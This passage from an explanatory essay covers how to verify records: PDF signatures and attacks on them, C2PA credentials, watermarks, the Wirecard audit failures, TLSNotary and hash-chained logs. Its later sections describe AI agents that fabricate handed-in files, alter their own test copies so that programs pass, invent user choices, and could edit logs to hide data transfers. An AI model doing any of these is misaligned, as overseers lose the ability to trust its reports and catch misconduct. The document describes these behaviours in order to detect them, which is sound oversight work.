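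If the customer changes the balance and the altered file hashes to 9, the signature still gives 4, and the viewer reports a mismatch. To pass the check, the customer would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 9. He could find one here by trying every number up to 33, but real keys are typically more than 600 digits long, too long for such a search to work.

So far the lender knows only that someone with the matching secret key signed the file. A forger could make his own pair of keys and claim they belong to the bank. To prevent this, a company called a certificate authority checks the bank's identity and signs a certificate linking the public key to the bank's name. PDF viewers come with a list of authorities they accept. If a thief copies the secret key, the authority can revoke the certificate.

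The lender still has to check the name on the certificate, because the valid signature on a statement may belong to the customer, or to a company whose name resembles the bank's, rather than to the bank.

If the name is right, a dishonest borrower can't produce a signed statement with a false balance unless he steals the key or has help inside the bank. He can still mislead the lender with a genuine statement, for example by borrowing money from a friend the day before the bank issues it.

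### What printing and scanning destroy

The signature is data in the file, so it is lost if the customer prints the statement and scans it. The scan is a new file with a different hash and no signature, and so is a photograph or screenshot. Some signed PDFs show a box with the signer's name, but on a scan that box is only a picture, and an image generator can draw one. The lender therefore needs the original file, and has to check the viewer's report on the signature rather than the look of the page.

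An issuer can keep a signature checkable on paper by printing a square barcode that contains the main facts and a signature on them, as the European Union did with its Covid certificates. A phone can read the barcode from paper or a screen. The signature protects only the facts in the barcode, so a checker has to compare them with the surrounding text.

A bigger limitation is that many issuers don't sign anything. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* notes that most certificates exchanged as PDFs today are unsigned, so it compares files with known ones from the same issuer.

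### Signed PDFs that displayed altered content

The PDF format allows people to add some content after signing, such as comments or a second signature, so PDF viewing software has to check whether each addition is harmless. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum repeatedly found ways to get harmful additions past this check.

In February 2019, researchers reported flaws in popular PDF viewers and online validation services that let someone change a signed document while the software still called the signature valid. The makers of the affected viewers fixed these flaws. *Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) reports that the fixes stopped all the 2019 attacks but not a new type, in which the forger prepares a document with two different contents, shows the signer one, and reveals the other after signing (Paganini, 2020, *Shadow attacks allow replacing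 content in signed PDF files*).

The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate 2 New Hacks to Modify Certified PDF Documents* (2021) describes two more attacks developed at the same university. They target PDFs whose signer has permitted certain later changes, and let a forger place new content over the original without invalidating the signature.

These attacks exploited how viewers interpreted and displayed the file, and didn't break the mathematics of signing. The attack with two contents threatens contracts more than bank statements, because the forger has to prepare the file before anyone signs it, and banks normally create their own statements. A lender should keep its viewer up to date and ask for a fresh copy if the viewer shows any change after signing.

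### What a Content Credential says about a picture

Content Credentials apply digital signatures to photographs and other media. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's basic unit, the manifest, as a signed set of statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. A hash ties the manifest to the file.

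A camera's manifest can record which device took the picture and when. An editing program can add a description of the changes, and an AI generator can record that it made the picture. The signature lets a checker detect later changes to this information and identify whose key signed it.

A signature doesn't guarantee that a record's statements are true or complete. Checking it can't reveal events that nobody recorded, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026). Legitimate signers can also sign misleading statements, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from C2PA co-founder Microsoft, says that trust in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer.

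An employee could support a false expense claim even more simply, by printing a forged receipt and photographing it with a camera that signs its pictures. The credential would accurately record that a camera took the photograph, but it would not show that the receipt was forged.

Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution can check that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject instead of a flat image on a screen. That should help with pictures of car damage or an accident. But a genuine receipt is nearly flat too, so the check probably can't distinguish it from a printed forgery.

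Credentials also get lost easily. Screenshot software saves the visible pixels in a new file without copying the manifest, and many websites and messaging apps discard it when they convert an uploaded picture. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a missing manifest therefore gives no information about where a file came from.

A credential that survives is useful only if someone checks for it. The Decoder found in 2025 that a receipt and a medical note it had forged with GPT-4o carried metadata identifying them as AI-generated, but the metadata was visible only with a special tool. An employer that collects original files and checks them automatically could catch employees who submit a generated receipt exactly as they downloaded it.

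### Nikon's faulty signatures

In August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera attach Content Credentials to photographs. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine signed and unsigned pictures into one image with a valid signature. He used this fault to make the camera sign an AI-generated image.

Nikon confirmed the fault on September 4. The next day it announced that it had suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon later said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued. The revocation also harmed honest photographers who had signed their pictures with those certificates,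 because a revoked certificate doesn't distinguish their pictures from false ones.

Revoking a certificate works only if whoever relies on it checks whether it has been revoked. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites continued to accept the falsified images. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis of C2PA by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), found the same problem months after Nikon's revocation. Adobe's checking tool showed the signature on the AI image as valid and another tool showed it as invalid, but neither reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

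C2PA's designers made it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked, because asking an online service about a certificate can reveal who is examining a file. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that checkers could instead download lists of revoked certificates, a method the standard forbids.

The researchers also found weaknesses that matter for evidence. Someone could replace the trusted timestamp on a signed file without detection. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored the location in a part of the file that the signature didn't protect, and after the researchers changed it, a checking tool displayed the false location. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed a check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. A federal rule requires some financial records to be kept for 25 months, which is longer than the gap between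 those two checks.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. Some of their suggestions appeared in version 2.3 of the standard, in January 2026, but they say version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

Young and colleagues are more optimistic, but they agree that a manifest from an ordinary offline camera can't give high confidence. They want cameras to do the signing in protected hardware. Version 2.3 also introduced security levels for certificates, so checking tools can distinguish well-protected devices from poorly protected ones.

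### Signing inside the camera sensor

Apple (2026) criticises C2PA systems for attaching metadata after capture, which leaves time for someone to tamper with the picture before the signing software receives it. The iPhone 18 Pro, released in September 2026, instead has an optional reference mode in which the image sensor itself signs the raw pixels.

Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each camera sensor creates its own secret key on the factory line and never releases it. The data it signs stays on the phone as a "digital negative". If the photographer later wants to prove what the sensor captured, Apple's servers check the signature, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign the result. The photographer can still edit the ordinary photo, but anyone comparing the two pictures will see what has changed.

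The phone also collects a signed time code from Apple every 15 minutes on average. It stores the latest one with the picture and requests another afterwards, which proves that the sensor captured the picture between those two times. If an employee claimed a dinner in March but the phone photographed the receipt in June, the employer would have good reason to ask why.

Gregory, who works at the human rights group WITNESS and has campaigned for such cameras for years, calls this the most reliable capture method so far. He notes that Apple doesn't say whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens. Even if they do, a paper receipt in an authentic photo could still be forged.

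Adoption of other systems also grew in 2026. OpenAI began adding a watermark as well as a Content Credential to supported images in May, and a watermark to supported audio in July. Google opened a public watermark detector worldwide in October, and Sony made its photo verification service available to individual photographers in December. But these systems only certify pictures from cameras or label the output of AI tools. A bank still has to sign its own statements, and proving what a website sent to a browser takes a different kind of tool.

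### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's system, in which an encoder slightly changes a picture after an AI model has made it, and a decoder can later look for those changes.

A much simpler scheme shows why such a signal can be both invisible and durable. Suppose an encoder secretly divides the pixels of a million-pixel picture into two equal groups. It raises the brightness of one group by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255 and lowers the other by 1, which nobody would notice. The decoder knows the groups and subtracts one group's average brightness from the other's.

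In a marked picture, the difference is about 2. In an unmarked one, it should be close to zero, with a typical variation (standard deviation) of

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{2 \times 50}{\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}} = 0.1$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their brightness, here 50. The signal is therefore 20 times the typical variation. If copying and compression weakened it to a quarter of its strength, it would still be five times the typical variation. An unmarked picture would reach that level by chance only about once in 3.5 million cases.

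The mark is also harder to detect in a smaller picture. With only 2,500 pixels, the typical variation would be 2, as large as the full signal, so the decoder couldn't reliably tell a marked picture from an unmarked one. Real systems also have to handle cropping and resizing, which move the pixels, so SynthID uses trained models instead of a fixed pattern like this.

### How well do watermarks survive?

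*SynthID-Image* reports that one version of the system did better than earlier watermarks on image quality, detection and resistance to a wide range of changes. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) says the system is designed to let a detector recover the mark after cropping, compression, filtering or a screenshot. An overseer needs the mark to survive these changes because people often make them for innocent reasons.

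But these claims come largely from Google. OpenAI, which uses SynthID for its own images, warns that compression, cropping, noise, edits and format conversion can degrade a watermark. Neither OpenAI's help page nor its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives a detection rate.

Business records stored as pure black-and-white images, such as faxes and some scans, are especially difficult to watermark because a pixel that can only be black or white can't be made slightly brighter. Young and colleagues say there are no robust methods for such images.

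Text is also difficult to watermark. OpenAI is preparing an invisible watermark for ChatGPT's text in the EU, according to ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026). But Young and colleagues note that text watermarks work less well on short passages and don't reliably survive paraphrasing, so they are unlikely to expose an invented log line or a two-sentence email.

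### What a watermark result means

OpenAI's watermark in a picture of a receipt is strong evidence that the picture passed through OpenAI's tools, but it doesn't prove that the receipt is false. An employee might have asked ChatGPT to brighten a dark photograph of a genuine receipt, and the new picture could carry the same watermark as a picture of an invented receipt. The employer should ask for the original photograph before accusing anyone.

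Young and colleagues also warn about "reversal" attacks, in which someone makes a genuine picture appear AI-generated or an AI-generated picture appear genuine. This is one reason they recommend extra safeguards before a company opens its watermark detector to the public.

A missing watermark is weak evidence that a record is genuine, as is a pass from a detection program. If 1% of receipts are forged, 60% of forgers use generators that add watermarks, and 90% of those watermarks are still detectable, then finding no watermark lowers the chance that a receipt is forged from 1% to about 0.5%. If all forgers switch to generators that don't add watermarks, the chance stays at 1%.

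An overseer may also need more than one detector. OpenAI's tool finds only OpenAI's signals. Google's covers its own AI tools and those of some partners, and *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that the detector will cover Apple's models "soon".

Neither detector can find a mark that a generator never added. An image watermark also would not reveal that a coding agent had changed a name in a bank's PDF. OpenAI now lets people check PDFs for signs that its tools processed them. This may catch some careless forgers, but a forger can edit a PDF with other software.

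Credentials and watermarks work better together. A watermark can contain a short identifier that lets a checker find a stored copy of the signed manifest, even after a website has removed the manifest from the file. Young and colleagues consider this combination the most promising way to get high-confidence results. If the two disagree, for example because a credential lists a camera as the source of a picture that carries an AI generator's watermark, the overseer has a specific reason to investigate.

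### Marking fakes or proving what is genuine

AI watermarks and the credentials on AI images identify content as AI-generated. They work only if the forger's tool adds them, and a forger can choose a tool that doesn't. Requiring a mark on every generated picture is especially hard because people can run open-source models on private computers.

Signatures from banks and cameras help people prove that a record is genuine. A bank can start signing its statements without any AI company's cooperation, and better image generators won't help a forger copy its signature. For an overseer checking a bank statement, a signature is much more useful than a watermark, which will be there only if the forger used a generator that adds one.

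The disadvantage is that honest people now need something to prove their honesty with, and many of them don't have it.

### Privacy and cost

A credential can reveal more than its owner intends. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* describes a hypothetical documentary filmmaker who records managers confronting workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group. Her editing software attaches her account details to every file by default, and she has never opened the panel to turn this off, so "her name travels with the file" (quoted in Masnick, 2026, *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*).

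The WITNESS report also warns that someone could track a photographer by combining times, locations and device identifiers from many published files. Governments could require people to attach their identity to what they publish. Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, told Fortune (2025) that many people think of C2PA as a labelling system and don't realise how much identifying information it may contain.

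Apple's system partly addresses this objection. An outsider can't tell whether two reference images came from the same phone, and Apple can revoke a fraudulent image without exposing the photographer. So a picture can be verified without identifying who took it, although software with poor default settings can still reveal a name.

Privacy is less of an obstacle for bank statements. A statement already names the customer, a lender needs to know who issued it, and the bank's signature adds no information about the customer.

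Cost is also a bigger problem for photographs than for bank statements. Apple's reference mode requires one of its newest and most expensive phones, and Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reports that Sony charges photographers for its service. Few employees will pay for either to claim an $84 dinner. A bank can spread the cost of signing over millions of statements, and free PDF viewers can check the signatures.

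### Honest people without credentials

As more honest people use credentials, records without them become more suspicious. Suppose 1,000 employees each submit a photograph of a receipt, and 900 of them are honest and 100 are dishonest. Suppose also that some of the honest employees' photographs are signed and none of the dishonest employees' are. This assumption favors the technology, since a dishonest employee could get a signed photograph by photographing a printed forgery.

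| Honest employees with a signed photograph | Honest employees without one | Dishonest employees without one | Share of unsigned claims that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 100 | 90% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

When few people have signing cameras, a missing credential is almost no evidence that a claim is false. At 90% adoption, a claim without one is slightly more likely to be false than true, even though the 90 honest employees whose claims still lack a credential have done nothing differently. They may have an older phone, or a messaging app may have removed the credential. A lender makes a similar inference when it assumes that an applicant without a payslip has a low income.

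Young and colleagues recognise the danger and call for research into how to display credentials without discrediting genuine media that lack them. Tan and colleagues recommend combining credentials with trained human reviewers and AI screening, which would mean a credential isn't the only way to pass. But neither suggestion changes the calculation in the table. If almost all honest people have credentials, an overseer will reasonably become more suspicious of those who don't.

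The fair response to a missing signature depends on how easily the person supplying the record could have got one. If a bank signs every statement and lets customers download new copies for free, a lender can reasonably refuse an unsigned PDF and ask for the signed one. But an employee who photographed a restaurant receipt last week with an old phone can't get a signature for that photograph. The employer could approve signed photographs faster and check unsigned ones against a card transaction or with the restaurant, without treating the missing signature as evidence of fraud.

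## When does getting a record from its source help?

A lender who doubts a bank statement can ask the bank for the balance. In direct confirmation like this, the overseer gets the fact from the bank, issuer or system concerned instead of from whoever supplied the record. This works even if the bank doesn't sign its statements, and however good the borrower's forgery is.

Getting a record from its source helps only if the question reaches the real source and the answer comes back without passing through whoever supplied the record. The source also needs to know the answer and have no reason to lie. At Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020, the auditor had confirmations from outside the company for years, but they didn't meet these conditions.

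### The missing €1.9 billion at Wirecard

Wirecard reported large profits from card payments that partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines supposedly processed for it. From 2015, a Singapore company called Citadelle supposedly held some of the proceeds as trustee in escrow accounts at a bank. By 2020, Wirecard put these balances at €1.9 billion.

EY, Wirecard's auditor, apparently did not ask Singapore's OCBC Bank to confirm that it held Wirecard's money. For 2016 to 2018, EY instead relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee, according to a Financial Times report based on anonymous sources and summarised in Fortune (Kahn, 2020, *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*). OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. An auditor at a rival firm called confirming bank balances "equivalent to day-one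 training at audit school".

Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), a report for the German parliament's inquiry, examined EY's files. The trustee's confirmations for 2015 and 2016 were not addressed to EY, and the investigators found no evidence in the files that EY had received them directly. They considered only what EY had documented and acknowledged that other papers might exist.

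The confirmations also looked odd. In 2016 the trustee's letterhead gave two different email addresses, one of them containing "yahoo", and the contact's name varied. When new letterhead arrived late that year, the trustee, a Singapore company, began writing dates in the German format. One account, which had held €84 million in November, had no year-end confirmation. A man who signed one of the confirmations was also company secretary at one of Wirecard's partners. The files contain no sign that EY followed up these inconsistencies.

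EY noticed one problem in 2016, when the trustee's first reply didn't match Wirecard's figures. *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that Wirecard's head of accounting told EY the reply covered only "direct cash" and a second would surely follow, because the trustee handled such matters in two departments. The same day, the trustee emailed Wirecard to confirm €150 million. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager who is now the main prosecution witness, told the court that in later years he made fake bank statements and balance confirmations in the trustee's name.

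He didn't need generative AI to do this. Today a model could give him consistent letterheads and date formats, which would remove some of the clues the investigators found, but OCBC's answer would have been the same.

### Asking a source that the supplier chose

The trustee was an intermediary, and Wirecard stood between EY and the trustee, as it did between EY and the partner companies. At the end of 2014 a Philippine partner, PayEasy, supposedly owed Wirecard €62.5 million, about 18% of all the group was owed. EY asked colleagues in the Philippines to check that PayEasy existed. They visited its address, but it had moved out. Its website didn't work, its telephone was always busy, and the companies regulator couldn't confirm that it was still active.

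On 13 March 2015, a person who said she was PayEasy's financial controller emailed an explanation to Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer. Marsalek forwarded it to the chief financial officer, who forwarded it to EY, all within 31 minutes. Rödl & Partner regards such emails as internal company evidence because they reached EY through Wirecard's board. EY recorded no objections.

Controlling the channel would not have been enough with these partners. From 2015 to 2017 EY also asked the partners in writing to confirm their balances, and the investigators found nothing unusual in how it controlled the sending and return of those requests. EY staff visited partners in Dubai, Manila and Singapore and looked at their systems. They made test purchases on merchants' websites and kept screenshots of the transactions from a partner's payment system. Yet Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*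 reports that the presiding judge in the Munich trial said in September 2026 that the court had found no sign that the partner business existed. The former chief executive, Markus Braun, maintains that the business was real and that others diverted the profits. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that the verdict is due on 14 January.

A likelihood ratio shows how much the choice of source matters. Suppose an independent bank confirms 95% of true balances, because some requests get lost, and 1% of false ones, because an employee occasionally lies. Its confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. If trustees also confirm 95% of true balances, but half of the companies with false balances can name a trustee who will vouch for them, a trustee's confirmation has a ratio of only 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. A partner's confirmation adds little if the partner and the trustee are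 working together.

In May 2020, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) still listed balance confirmations from partners and trustees among the evidence for the company's revenue. By then Wirecard claimed the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June both banks told EY they could not match the account numbers to any account, according to Philstar (2020). Inquirer's *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims* reports that one of the banks, BPI, told EY that a certificate listing Wirecard's money was "bogus". EY refused to sign Wirecard's accounts, and the company collapsed within days.

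Even a real bank can give a false answer if the request reaches the wrong person. An official quoted in Inquirer's *Officials* said at least two junior branch employees of the Philippine banks had issued the false certificates. Brian Fox, who founded an electronic confirmation service, told Kahn that the insider in such frauds is rarely the person authorised to confirm balances. Auditors therefore have to check who is answering as well as which bank they have reached.

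Auditors also have to find the bank's address themselves. In the Parmalat fraud, exposed in 2003, the Italian food company gave its auditors a confirmation address that belonged to one of its lawyers. Fox admits that he never checked an address when he was an auditor.

In a statement quoted by Kahn, EY argued that a fraud like this can escape even very thorough auditors. That is a fair point about the partners, who answered letters and received visitors, but it is much less convincing for the bank balances, because OCBC had no such account to confirm. EY might have needed the trustee's permission to ask OCBC, since the trust agreement gave Wirecard no right to bank statements or confirmations. But an auditor has good reason not to accept a balance of hundreds of millions of euros if the trustee won't let the bank confirm it. The German parliament's inquiry also blamed EY, and one of its members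 said EY "could and should have noticed" the fraud, according to the Daily Herald.

### What auditing standards require

The US audit regulator, the PCAOB (2023), has since replaced its standard on confirmation, AS 2310. The previous version was more than 30 years old, and the PCAOB wanted the new one to account for electronic communication and for companies that pass requests between auditors and banks. The new standard applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

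CPA Practice Advisor (2023) describes a requirement that auditors normally either confirm cash held by third parties or directly access information that a knowledgeable outside source maintains. For direct access, an auditor might use a read-only login from the bank. Watching a client's employee log in would be weaker evidence, because the employee controls the screen.

AS 2310 also makes the auditor responsible for choosing what to confirm, sending the requests and receiving the replies, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. Auditors can't rely solely on "negative" requests, which ask the recipient to reply only if the figure is wrong. Silence is weak evidence that the figure is right, because people also ignore letters. If nobody replies when a balance is right and 30% of recipients reply when it is wrong, silence is only about 1.4 times as likely (1 / 0.70) when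 the balance is right as when it is wrong.

Some sources don't answer ordinary requests either. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Modernizes Audit Standard for Confirmation* mentions objections that auditors who ask Medicare, the US public health insurer, about money it owes may never hear back. The standard therefore describes when auditors should use other procedures, but these can easily end up relying on the supplier's own records. In the 2014 Wirecard audit, EY asked a group of ordinary customers to confirm €11.3 million and got outside confirmation for only 10% of it. For the rest, it accepted internal notes from Marsalek.

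The international standard, ISA 505, likewise requires auditors to control the process and make sure requests are properly addressed. It still allows auditors to rely on negative requests alone in some low-risk cases. Ireland's version bans negative requests and has stronger rules on investigating replies that don't match, according to CPA Ireland (2024). The IAASB, which writes the international standard, discussed a full draft of a revision in September 2026 and will open a public consultation in February 2027 if it approves the draft in December, according to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). The board aims to issue the final text in early 2028, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026).

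I doubt that stricter wording in the auditing standards alone would have saved Wirecard's investors. The German standards that applied to EY already treated a company's internal notes as weaker evidence than outside confirmation. EY's files show that its team knew the partner business was important and risky and called in forensic specialists, but then accepted explanations from the people it was checking.

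### Data feeds instead of uploaded documents

Writing to a bank to confirm a record makes sense for €1.9 billion but not for an $84 dinner. For small sums, a permanent connection to the source can confirm records much more cheaply.

When an employee pays with a company card, the card issuer can send the merchant, date and amount directly to the employer's expense system. If the issuer reports $34, changing the receipt to $84 doesn't change the amount on record. The issuer's data usually doesn't show what the employee bought, so the employer may still want an itemised receipt to tell a business dinner from a personal one.

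Open banking does something similar for loan applications. The borrower logs in at the bank and gives permission, and the bank sends balances and transactions to the lender, often through a licensed intermediary. The borrower never handles the file. A lender can also look up income in a payroll database, which gets its figures from employers or their payroll companies.

These connections prevent the forgery in the loan study by Ren and colleagues, in which agents put fictitious names on genuine statements, as long as the lender also checks the account holder's name against a verified identity. They don't prevent every fraud. Borrowed money can inflate a balance, though a few months of transactions would show the sudden deposit. The owner of a sham company can report a false salary to a payroll database, and the lender will then receive that false figure from the database.

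It is hard to say how much data feeds reduce fraud. Ren and colleagues didn't test independent verification. Kahn's article credits Fox's network with exposing a $215 million fraud at the commodities broker Peregrine. This suggests a direct channel can work, but it is one case, and the article relies heavily on the network's founder. The network connected about 5,000 banks in 2020. Fox said he knew of corrupt executives who deliberately chose obscure foreign banks outside it, and the banks Wirecard named weren't members.

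That kind of avoidance can also make a vendor's figures misleading. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, 50 of them false, and lets applicants either connect a bank account or upload a PDF. If 800 honest applicants connect and everyone else uploads, the vendor can truthfully report no fraud among connected accounts and 25% among uploads, but the lender has still received all 50 false applications. Measuring the effect of requiring a connection would mean comparing total fraud losses at similar lenders that do and don't require one, and checking whether the fraudsters had moved to other lenders.

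### Proving what a website sent

If a bank offers no data feed, the borrower can probably still see his balance on its website. A screenshot of that page proves little, though, because he can edit the page in his browser first.

The encrypted connection doesn't help him prove it either. His browser and the bank's server set up shared secret keys that protect their messages. The browser can check that a page came from the bank because only the bank's server has the same keys. But the borrower could use his browser's copy of the keys to make a false page that passes the same check, so a saved copy of the session doesn't prove to anyone else what the bank sent.

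The TLSNotary protocol solves this by adding another party, the notary, to the session. The borrower's computer and the notary each hold part of the key. If the key were the number 9, for example, the borrower might hold 4 and the notary 5, and neither would know the total. They do the necessary calculations together, using a method that keeps each part secret, so neither can fake a message from the bank on its own. The notary then signs a record of the session without having seen the page, and the borrower gives the signed record to the lender.

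According to *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024), the connection looks ordinary to the bank's server, so the bank doesn't have to cooperate. The lender can identify the website from its security certificate. The borrower can black out parts of the page, or use a further proof to show, for example, that the balance is above $4,000 without revealing the exact amount.

The lender has to trust the notary, because a borrower and a notary who combined their parts of the key could forge a session. The lender can avoid this by acting as the notary itself, but then it has to take part in the session. *VET Your Agent* (2025) states that nobody can forge an acceptable proof if the notary and the website behave correctly and keep their signing keys secret. An independent organisation can run the notary, or the notary can run inside protected hardware.

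The proof covers only what the website sent. Anyone can set up a website with an address like a bank's, fill it with false balances and prove a genuine session with it, so the lender must check that the address belongs to the bank. A borrower could also reveal his savings but black out an overdraft on the same page, so the lender should decide in advance which parts it needs to see. If a trustee had run its own website for Wirecard's balances, a perfect proof of what that website displayed would not have shown EY whether the money existed.

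*VET Your Agent* applies these proofs to AI agents. An agent could prove what a web service returned to it while hiding passwords and confidential instructions. An overseer with access to the same service may find it simpler to query it directly.

### Checking an agent's work without its records

Agents sometimes fabricate the files they hand in, but much of their work leaves a result that an overseer can examine directly. If an agent says its program passed all the tests, the overseer can copy the program to a machine the agent can't reach and run the tests there. The overseer should use a separate copy of the tests, because the agent may have changed its own copy so that the program would pass. This doesn't show whether the agent ran the tests earlier, but that usually matters less than whether the program works now.

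An agent may report that it corrected 500 customer addresses and attach a screenshot. The overseer can query the database through a separate read-only account. This would also reveal changes to records the agent should have left alone. If the agent says it downloaded a policy report, the overseer can fetch the report from the publisher and compare the two files.

Repeating a long task in full may take as much work as doing it without the agent, so the overseer can check a random part of it instead. For the agent that said it had checked 80 files after opening 11, suppose a quarter of the 69 unopened files, about 17, contain a fault. An overseer who carefully reviews 10 of the 80 files, chosen at random, has about a 92% chance of including at least one of those 17.

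A query can return false information if the data behind it is false. The agent that invented a user's design choices saved them in a file that other agents treated as settled. Querying that file would return the invented choices and seem to confirm the agent's account, so the overseer would have to ask the user. Reruns can mislead too, because some tests pass or fail by chance or depend on an outside service that has since changed.

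### When asking the source doesn't work

A supplier can invent a source as well as a record. A borrower can list a fictitious employer with a friend's telephone number, and the friend will confirm the salary. Looking up the employer independently exposes careless attempts, but registering a small company is cheap in many countries. EY's checks established that PayEasy was registered. The overseer therefore needs evidence that the source does real business with people other than the supplier.

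Sources may also be unable to confirm an honest person's claim. A street vendor who sold lunch for cash may have no record of the sale, and a restaurant may have closed. An employer who refused every expense claim that the source couldn't confirm would penalize some honest employees because of where they ate.

Asking the source can also reveal more than the decision requires. A lender with access to a borrower's bank account can see his medical bills, donations and nights out when it only needs to know his income. Calling an employer may reveal to a manager that an employee is applying for a loan or another job. A bank can reduce the problem by answering a narrow question, such as whether the applicant's average monthly pay exceeds $3,000.

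Some facts have no source that an overseer can consult later. A bank can look up last year's balance because it kept a record, but nobody can repeat an unrecorded phone call or see again what a screen displayed at 3 pm. Rerunning an agent's tests won't show whether it copied confidential data to another server last Tuesday. The overseer can find that out only if some system recorded the transfer when it happened and the agent couldn't change the record afterwards.

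## What makes a system log trustworthy?

Suppose a company's server keeps a log of the customer records that an AI agent sends to other machines. These are last Tuesday's entries:

```
14:02  agent sent 40 records to 203.0.113.9
15:10  agent sent 12 records to 203.0.113.9
16:45  agent sent 25 records to 203.0.113.9
```

If the agent has permission to write to this plain-text file, it can change 40 to 4, or delete the line, and the file will look as complete as before.

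Editing a log convincingly used to take a lot of work. To hide the first transfer, someone would also have to remove the lines about opening the file and connecting to the network, correct any running totals, and avoid leaving a suspicious gap in the timestamps. A coding agent can now do most of this quickly. But if the company's firewall also recorded the transfer, the agent can't change that record without access to the firewall.

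### How well do language models imitate logs and computers?

Much of the evidence comes from honeypots, decoy computers that security teams set up to watch attackers. In some newer honeypots, a language model invents the computer's reply to each command the attacker types. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these systems, includes a test where only 52% of the responses from a GPT-3.5 honeypot were convincing.

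*LLMHoney* (Malhotra, 2025) tested 13 models on imitating a Linux computer's responses to 138 common commands. The best took about three seconds to reply, and the smallest often gave wrong answers or stopped imitating the computer. In *SBASH* (2025), nine people used an imitation computer for five minutes each. They complained about its speed and about basic functions that didn't work, such as pressing the up arrow to repeat a command.

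These flaws would matter less in a forged log. A forger can wait three seconds for each line and correct mistakes before submitting the file, and a reader can't test a saved text file by pressing the up arrow. The models in these tests were also small or are now old. A long forged log still has to stay consistent, which is also hard for a honeypot. According to *ReconPotBench* (2026), researchers now ask whether an imitation stays believable as an attacker keeps using it, not just whether a model can answer a single command.

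Other researchers generate whole logs to train and test security software. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) explains that earlier generators filled in fixed templates, whereas language models can write varied messages to fit a scenario. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) keeps records from contradicting one another by having an ordinary program decide what each employee did and produce the logs, while language models write only the surrounding prose. A forger could use the same method to make several logs agree.

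Altering a few lines of a genuine log is easier than inventing a whole one. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers notice such changes in records of AI agents' work. They copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or invented one message or tool result in each copy. They kept fixing their method until a strong AI model, shown both versions side by side, could no longer pick out the altered one more often than chance. Readers then judged single records without seeing the other version.

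| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 10 |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 2.0 |

Claude's flags were useful evidence, but it missed half of the altered copies and did no better on large changes than on small ones. Careful reading is therefore a weak safeguard for a log that someone had the chance to edit.

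### A chain of three entries

A hash chain makes later edits detectable by arithmetic. Each entry stores a hash calculated from its own content and from the hash of the entry before it. A toy version for the log of transfers uses the number of records sent, $x_i$, and the previous hash, $h_{i-1}$:

$$h_i = (7h_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 100$$

If the chain starts from 5, the first hash is 7 × 5 + 40 = 75. For the second, 7 × 75 + 12 = 537, and dividing by 100 leaves a remainder of 37. For the third, 7 × 37 + 25 = 284, which leaves 84.

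| Entry | Records sent | Original hash | Hash if entry 1 said 4 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 75 | 39 |
| 2 | 12 | 37 | 85 |
| 3 | 25 | 84 | 20 |

If the agent changes 40 to 4 and leaves the hashes alone, a checker calculates 39 for the first entry but finds 75 in the file. If the agent also changes that hash to 39, the second entry's hash is wrong, because it should now be 85. Correcting the second hash makes the third one wrong.

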